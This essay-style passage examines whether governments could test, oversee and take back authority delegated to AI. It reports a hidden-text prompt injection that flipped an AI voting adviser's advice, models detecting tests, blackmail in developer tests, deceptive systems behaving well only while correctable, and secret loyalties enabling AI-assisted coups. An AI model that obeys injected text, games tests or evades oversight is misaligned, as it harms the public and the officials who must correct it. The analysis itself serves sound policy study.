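A careful government would test an AI before giving it any authority, but the tests may not show whether it would serve the public. An AI that pursues the public's goal and one that behaves well only while people can correct it may give the same answers in every test. Training does not easily distinguish between them either, because it rewards the answers, not the goals behind them.

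How much the tests reveal depends on whether the system can recognise them. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the system would misuse real power, and it then passes 1,000 tests. If a bad system could recognise every test, it would have passed them all anyway, so the officials should still put the risk at 10%. If it mistook one test in 100 for the real thing and misbehaved each time, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be

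*0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004*

The officials could then be almost certain that the system was not of this kind. But models increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being studied. Free Systems, the newsletter of Andrew Hall, whose proposal for AI delegates came up earlier, reports clear evidence of this in the responses of some models it tested.

A system with no hidden aim could also behave differently in power than in testing, because it would meet situations the tests hadn't covered. Researchers can't easily simulate years of running a real tax office, with influence over who audits the accounts and which statistics the government publishes, even if they can simulate the office itself.

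Developers have already caught some models misbehaving in tests. Free Systems notes that in Anthropic's research, models resorted to blackmail in certain situations to reach their goals. The models may have been playing a role suggested by the situation rather than pursuing a lasting aim, but a ministry would suffer the same harm either way. Tests can catch such behaviour, which is encouraging, but they can't show how many similar problems they missed. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it rates the safety of its own model. And a model that poses little risk when it writes software under supervision would not necessarily pose little risk if it controlled a national budget.

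### How outsiders could influence its decisions

Shareholder votes give an early idea of how people might manipulate a public AI. Investment firms vote on thousands of company proposals a year and have mostly followed two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 the asset-management arm of the American bank JPMorgan replaced such advisers with an internal AI platform. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 shareholder meetings a year, makes recommendations to portfolio managers and manages the votes, according to *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026).

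Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes how Hall built two AI voting advisers and tried to fool them. He gave the first his own views on corporate governance. It advised him to vote against a proposal that Microsoft report on human-rights risks from its AI systems, which was how he would have voted. He then hid a claim in the proposal that large investors supported it, in text that the AI could read but people could not see. The adviser told him to vote for the proposal.

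The second adviser had instructions based on ISS's principles and agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals. It was harder to sway, but it reversed its advice on a proposal about diversity at Disney after Hall added a section describing the issue as a priority for institutional investors. In a later summary, Hall writes that small wording changes easily flip such recommendations. But the two reversals he describes came from added text and false or unsupported claims, so they show that an attack can work, but not how often.

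Human advisers can be influenced too. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave an AI the ISS guidelines and found that it matched ISS on 75% of proposals. Disagreements were more common at companies that disclosed using a governance consultant, which is consistent with companies influencing ISS. An AI that only applies the written rules might resist such influence better than people do.

Companies have already begun to adapt to AI advisers. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that companies and activist investors treat each language model as a separate adviser and refine their material for it. It reports 41% support for companies from the AI search engine Perplexity and 23% from Google's Gemini.

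Lobbyists would have a financial reason to study an AI that handed out public money, since a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Spending $1 million to find a trick would lose money if it won a single $500 benefit, but it would bring in $5 million if it won 10,000 of them.

### Sources, drift and committees of AI agents

People can influence an AI without attacking it if they supply much of what it reads. Using 36,300 invented voter profiles, Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models from three companies which party to support in Japan's 2026 Lower House election. Changing a profile's policy positions moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing details such as gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7 points.

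Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that all five models it tested overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though several other parties held broadly similar positions. The likely reason is that the models could read a great deal from the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the sources a model can retrieve may matter as much as its training.

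*Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a Danish study in which chatbots recommended some parties to invented voters far more often than others. A ministry's AI could similarly favor a trade association's positions if the association published hundreds of free reports and its critics published behind a paywall.

The work an AI does may also change the views it expresses. In the overwork experiment, Hall's team ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent summarised a technical document as part of a team of four. The manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents, with clear feedback, and made the other half revise adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether the manager threatened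 to replace poor performers.

Afterwards the agents answered questions about politics on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had faced repeated rejection were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Average answers moved by about 2% to 5% of the scale, fairly large compared with the usual variation in Sonnet's answers. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read notes from the rejected workers also expressed more critical views, even though their own work was easy.

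In the experiment, unexplained rejection rather than the length of the task changed what the agents said, and the researchers did not measure whether it also changed their decisions. Free Systems later summarised this as a sign that agents' preferences drift as they work, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. Still, a benefits system that handles thousands of angry appeals and keeps notes for itself could gradually become more lenient or more severe without anyone changing its mandate. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the notes, clearing them regularly and giving the system the same sample cases every month to see whether its decisions have changed.

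Several AI agents that had to agree on each decision might be harder to manipulate than one. Hall tried something like this by giving a set of agents different goals and asking them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they accomplished almost nothing of substance. One experiment can't show that committees of AI agents always end up this way, and better rules might have helped. But a government could not assume that adding more agents would provide the same checks as a committee of people.

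### What an owner could do without officials

Hall describes a citizen who asks her AI delegate to file a complaint against the company that makes it. The company can change the delegate's behavior at any time, so she can't be sure it will file the complaint. He notes that the "constitutions" AI companies have published for their models don't solve this, because each company writes, interprets and enforces its own and can rewrite it whenever it likes. A company whose model ran several ministries could influence all of them with one update.

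A government that owned its AI would avoid dependence on a company but might become more dangerous itself. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. One commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. The members who were inside voted to end martial law, and it was over within hours.

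Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officials, each of whom would obey with a probability of 80%. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

*0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01*

Real officials watch one another, so the true chance that all 20 would obey could be much higher. But 20 copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so whoever controls the model has to get only that one model to obey.

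*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems openly loyal to the leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army or police later buy, and the model could pass that loyalty on if it helps develop its successors. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and carry out cyberattacks better than their opponents. The report recommends that developers check models for secret loyalties and that no small group have sole access to the strongest ones.

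Nobody has used AI to carry out a coup, and doing so would take far more than a system that calculates benefits, because people with weapons still hold much of a state's physical power. The risk grows each time AI takes over a task that an official could have refused to do. A government could order even a benefits system to stop payments to districts that voted for the opposition, and the caseworkers who might have leaked the order would be gone.

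### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One response is to build AI that can refuse orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should obey their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would follow the law only as far as needed to keep its principal out of trouble.

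O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show a gap in American law. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. To punish him, the warden forges a doctor's note to the pharmacist stopping the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI, the prisoner may get nothing. The law allows him to sue a "person", which the AI is not. He may also have no claim against the pharmacist, who was deceived, and in some states he can't sue the state itself. Lawsuits wouldn't deter the AI either, so O'Keefe and colleagues want it to obey the law from the start.

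Their proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the rights of a person. A government would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive role. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) also make this point in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. Courts could cancel orders from a lawless agent, and the state could restrict its AI to chips that reject uncertified agents.

The law has some advantages over a list of moral values as a limit on AI. Elected legislatures write much of it, it comes from a fairly small set of recognised texts, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that language models have become much better at legal reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, but its o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025.

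The law is often unclear, however, and somebody has to decide which reading the AI follows. If the AI relied on its own judgement, it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them across the whole government. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. A president who wanted to use soldiers against protesters could first declare this lawful, and it isn't obvious whether the AI should accept that interpretation.

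Giving courts the last word concentrates power in a different place, because a single judge's mistake could change the behaviour of every government AI on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such cases first.

Strict obedience to the law can also do harm. People who support speed limits would still resent a penalty for every small breach, and legislators may have written some rules without expecting full enforcement. An autonomous weapon that applied the laws of war too cautiously might refuse to fire at a lawful target and leave its own side's soldiers exposed. Some participants at the 2025 workshop worried that putting legal duties on AI would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Others thought the duties would be unworkable unless AI also had some rights, since a fair hearing might require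 someone to speak for it. But few disputed that the threat of a lawsuit restrains a government's AI less than it restrains a human official.

More basically, developers do not yet know how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals they choose, including obeying the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's technical limits as well as its legal basis. An AI that behaved well only in tests could pass a test of law-following. The owner might also retrain a system after it had passed.

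A law-following AI would also follow bad laws. In March 1933 the German parliament, with many of its members under arrest or in hiding, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent. An AI that followed the legal texts might have treated the cabinet's later decrees as binding. The proposal therefore offers most protection where courts and parliaments can still resist the government. It could make a sudden seizure of power harder there, because every copy of the AI would refuse to take part.

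### How much evidence a mandate requires

The amount of evidence a government needs depends on how much damage the system could do. When a system has made *n* independent decisions without a serious failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below

*3 / n*

Suppose a city lets an AI decide whether to waive late fees on water bills. Each decision saves $10 of staff time, and the worst mistake costs $1,000. Using the AI is worthwhile if serious mistakes occur less than once in 100 decisions, so 300 decisions without one would be reasonable evidence that it is. The city could collect this evidence in a few weeks while officials still checked every case.

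Suppose a country considers giving an AI control of the national budget. The country expects to gain $1 billion a year, but the worst failure would cost $1 trillion. The arrangement is worthwhile only if such failures happen less than once every 1,000 years on average. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a failure, though realistic simulations could supply some of that experience.

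A clean record is also not enough, because the formula holds only if future decisions are like past ones. For the water bills, the city should pay outsiders to try to manipulate the system and publish how often they succeed. It should also let independent auditors confirm that the version in use is the one they tested, and require more than one office to approve any change to it. These checks are affordable for a small system, and a mistake that gets through would not ruin anyone.

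An AI's success with water bills would be weak evidence that it could be trusted with the national budget. Nobody would spend $1 million to avoid a late fee, but a bank or a foreign government might spend far more than that to influence a budget. The AI's owner would also have more to gain from interfering. A government that wanted to expand the AI's mandate would therefore have to repeat the tests at each stage, against better-funded attackers and with auditors whom neither the minister nor the supplier could dismiss.

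Limits on what the AI may change, like the cap on tax rises in the earlier example, reduce the evidence needed to justify trusting it. If parliament restricted the system so that its worst failure would cost $20 billion, a gain of $1 billion a year would justify a failure rate of up to one in 20 years. Showing that the rate was that low would take 60 years of operation without such a failure. Twelve regions could supply this in five years if their results were independent, but they would not be fully independent because all twelve would use the same model. A flaw that appeared only in a banking crisis would stay hidden in every region until a crisis came. By then, officials who had stopped making these decisions might find it hard to take over.

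## Whether authority given to AI could be taken back

Taking a decision back from software is easy when people have already made their own version of it. In 2020 the pandemic stopped the A-level exams that British university places depend on, and England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set the grades. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had assessed. Pupils protested, and four days after the results were released the government switched to the teachers' grades. It could move so quickly because every school had already submitted them. Without them, the government would still have had the legal power to scrap the algorithm's results, but it would have had no other grades to use.

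Rost treats the ability to correct or shut down an AI authority as a separate condition from legitimacy and accountability. An identifiable human institution must have both the right and the ability to stop the system. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to want this even when an AI governs well. He thinks people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it.

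Ending an AI's authority doesn't undo what it did. If an AI system floods a valley, a parliament can dismiss it, but the villagers' houses will still be under water. A government therefore has reason not to authorize an AI to take irreversible actions, even when it could withdraw the AI's authority within a day.

### Whether people catch the system's mistakes

Most governments that use such software rely on an official who can overrule it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws and policy documents on this kind of oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green then reviewed the research on how people use automated advice and concluded that people mostly can't provide the protection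 these policies promise.

People who supervise a machine often defer to it. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events. Students whose usually reliable aid failed to flag the same events responded correctly to only 59%. Police in London did something similar when they tested live facial recognition. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray analysed 42 matches from the trials. Officers judged 26 of them credible, but only 8 proved correct.

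When officials do overrule the software, they often make things worse. Green cites evidence that American judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended releasing and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's reasoning does not reliably help, because in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

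Overseeing AI also gets harder as the AI improves. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors 80%. If there are two possible diagnoses, a doctor's review helps only when more than half of her overrides are right, so she has to recognise the mistakes of an AI that is usually more accurate than she is. In-Mind reports that where AI outperforms people, involving them tends to make its decisions less accurate.

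The European Commission tested oversight of biased software on about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the professionals' own prejudices. An earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), put more emphasis on how often they ignored the advice altogether.

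Oversight can work. Green notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors in a tool that scored reports of neglect. They probably had an advantage over many overseers because they also had the details of each report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that, for oversight to work, overseers must know that they may override the system, practise on cases where it is wrong, see how confident it is, and be able to slow the queue without damaging their careers.

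Much of this evidence comes from software far weaker than today's AI. A better system would make fewer mistakes, but officials would probably find the remaining ones harder to notice.

### Losing the skill to take over

People who stop doing a task also get worse at it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced an AI that highlights suspicious spots, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients. Some months afterwards, working without the AI, they found one in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

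Weak skills among staff are more dangerous when a system acts quickly. In August 2012 faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders. Staff had the authority to stop it but did not know what was wrong. They made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working properly. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

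A welfare ministry has more time, but the cost of switching its system off can grow every year. Suppose that in the first year, going back to human decisions would cost $5 million in overtime. The minister would do it to stop a fault that cost families $10 million. Ten years later the old offices have closed, and going back would cost $500 million in late payments and hurried recruitment. The minister still has the legal power to switch the system off, but she now has a reason to tolerate any fault that does less than $500 million of damage.

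Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that the leading AI companies could raise their prices once a customer has cut its workforce and rebuilt its operations around their product. A ministry that had replaced its caseworkers with AI would be in the same position.

### Losing influence without a coup

So far the government has wanted to keep control and found it difficult. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments could also lose their reasons to listen to citizens. The political part of their argument runs roughly as follows:

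1. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI and robots take over more and more of this work, and taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages.
3. Strikes, tax revolts and refusals to serve then do less damage, so a government loses less by ignoring the people behind them.
4. AI also gives states more influence over what people read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.
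5. Citizens with less influence win fewer laws that protect their income and their vote, and this weakens them further.

No one has to seize power or break a law, and elections may continue throughout. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated people well because they needed them.

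A general strike could put less pressure on a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending. If a strike stopped that income for a month, the government would lose nearly $7 billion. If AI companies paid $90 billion and workers $10 billion, the same strike would cost it less than $1 billion.

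Oil states are a partial test, since they too can fund themselves without taxing many workers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Existing institutions may therefore protect citizens for a long time, though even oil states have needed human soldiers and officials.

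Carvalho describes a worse outcome, which he calls a tail risk (unlikely but extreme). In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear falling behind China exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and support them with public money. The companies buy up other industries, and could cripple a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a general strike would. The rich also stop depending on workers, so they have little reason to pay for schools, pensions or a basic income. Feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, but a family whose robots grow its food and build its houses needs nobody else, and is hard to tax because it buys and sells so little.

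The danger from a few dominant companies depends on advanced AI staying expensive. Carvalho thought this danger had become less likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. But cheap AI would not make the rich need workers again.

Both arguments may understate the power of the vote. OECD countries spend about 8% of national output on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work and will not be called on to fight. They do so partly because pensioners vote in large numbers. This example is reassuring only while elections can still remove a government, and pensioners also have support from working children who expect to grow old.

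### Whether anyone would let this happen

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, makes several objections. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the AI. They could have AI invest on their behalf, and governments could tax AI's earnings heavily. Heads of government and of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people, unless the AI is misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

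Formal ownership may protect people less than Davidson assumes. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. British kings did, however, notice that they were losing power, and sometimes fought wars to keep it. Davidson's correction makes little difference to most citizens, who have lost the means to take power back whether a few owners or no humans hold it.

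Davidson also points out that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the pressures that worsen it but leave out those that counter it. People organise, protest and form parties, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. The pupils who defeated the exam algorithm fit his account. But they could see the harm on a single day and knew whom to blame, whereas people who lose influence slowly might never have such a clear moment to react to.

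Davidson's most basic objection is that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This is a fair reply to the view that delegation is always a loss, but it assumes that people could tell whether the AI was well aligned. If they had judged it wrongly, they would want to be able to take the authority back.

### Pressure from rival states

A government that understands that authority given to AI may be hard to take back may still delegate because its rivals do. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One requires officials to review every major decision and grows by 2% a year, while the other lets AI decide and grows by 4%. After 35 years the second economy is nearly twice as large and can pay for a much larger army. The first country may copy the second even if both would prefer a world in which people stayed in charge.

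This pressure is strongest where speed decides who wins, as in missile defence or cyberattacks, and where companies can move abroad to escape slow regulators. It is much weaker for pensions or water charges, because processing benefit claims faster gives a country no military advantage. Delegation also gives no advantage if the system makes expensive mistakes. Australia, for example, had to repay the money it collected through Robodebt.

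Rivals can agree on limits, as the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Davidson thinks wider agreements are feasible because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. But such agreements would be difficult to verify because inspectors can't easily tell whether a general considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

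### One authority for the whole world

A single world authority would end this competition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI.

An AI singleton could keep promises that no present government can. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight because a growing power can't commit to honouring a bargain once it is stronger, so a neighbour attacks while it still has a chance of winning. An authority stronger than both states could guarantee the bargain. It could also stop arms races and enforce limits on pollution that every country wants the others to observe.

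The same supremacy would preserve its mistakes. Human dictators die, their officials desert them, and their subjects can see that people live better elsewhere, as East Germans could on West German television. An AI need not die, copies of it would not desert, and there would be no elsewhere. If the chance of correcting an error in any year is *p*, the error lasts on average

*1 / p years*

With a 5% chance each year, that is 20 years. With a chance of one in 10,000, it is 10,000 years.

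Giving an AI authority that cannot be taken back could go badly even if its makers were careful. In 1700, few governments saw anything wrong with slavery. If they had given authority to an AI that pursued their goals and that nobody could change, it might still be returning runaway slaves to their owners today.

### Keeping promises and correcting mistakes

A national government faces a smaller version of the same problem. If it can overrule an AI whenever it likes, people have no more reason to trust the AI's promises than the government's, but giving up that power would also leave it unable to correct the AI.

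The earlier bargain between citizens and an elite shows how much permanence a promise needs, since the elite accepts reform only if it puts the chance of payment at 0.8 or higher. Suppose the payment is due in ten years, and an AI controls the money. If an ordinary majority could redirect it, and there were a 10% chance each year of a majority that wanted to, the chance of payment would be

*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35*

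If redirecting it took votes in two successive parliaments, and this cut the risk to 2% a year, the chance would be

*0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82*

That is just enough, so the promise has to be hard but not impossible to break. The slow procedure also delays the correction of errors. The reform leaves the country as a whole better off by 20, so an AI error that cost 5 a year and took four years to correct would use up the whole benefit.

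The conflict becomes milder if the government separates the promise from the AI's other decisions. Paying a fixed sum on a fixed date requires only reliability, so the citizens could put the money in a trust that a court enforces and keep the right to switch off the AI at any time. This won't work for promises that require judgement. The guarantor of a peace treaty, for example, may have to decide whether a factory is making fertiliser or explosives, and the two sides would then have to choose whether to keep the power to overrule the guarantor.

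Britain lets its central bank set interest rates but keeps a limited power to overrule it. A 1998 law allows the Treasury to give the Bank of England instructions on rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the Treasury has to lay the order before parliament, and the order lapses within three months. No government used this power in its first 25 years. Under a similar rule for AI, a minister would have to overrule the system in public. This would discourage her from breaking a promise for a small gain but still let her act in an emergency.

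### Ways to keep delegation reversible

If the law sets an expiry date, the AI's authority ends unless parliament renews it. Experience with such dates is mixed. The US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Legislators are even more likely to renew an AI's mandate if there is no other way to do the work by then, so the law should require a working alternative well before the vote.

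Narrow mandates reduce how much a government would have to take back. But Rost warns that a system better than people at every task would create constant pressure to widen its mandate. Even narrow mandates can be hard to take back if many of them depend on the same system. If twelve ministries each gave one small task to the same company's model, the government could not switch the model off without disrupting all twelve.

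Using several independent systems would let a ministry drop one supplier and carry on with another, and comparing the systems' answers would reveal some mistakes. If three systems each err in 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. But AI systems' errors are related. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement between systems is therefore weak evidence that they are right, but officials can still use disagreement to choose which cases to examine.

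A staged transfer would extend the AI's authority only after it had performed well at the previous stage. Governments should also test the human overseers at each stage. The Parliament Magazine published a call for mandatory tests of human oversight after an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm. For example, a government could slip 100 wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the officials catch, much as airports test security staff with images of fake weapons. If they caught only 30, their approval would not be a real safeguard. The government could also switch the system off for a week each year to see whether the office could still work without it.

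That drill requires people who know how to do the job, and keeping some of them need not be expensive. Suppose a benefits office handles a million claims a year and gives a random 5% to officials. At 20 minutes a claim and 1,600 working hours a year, those 50,000 claims would take about ten people. Comparing their decisions with the AI's would also show whether the AI still made better ones, and any family that did worse because an official handled its claim could ask for a second decision. Ten people could not replace the system immediately, since a million claims would take about 208, but they could handle the most urgent cases and train the additional staff.
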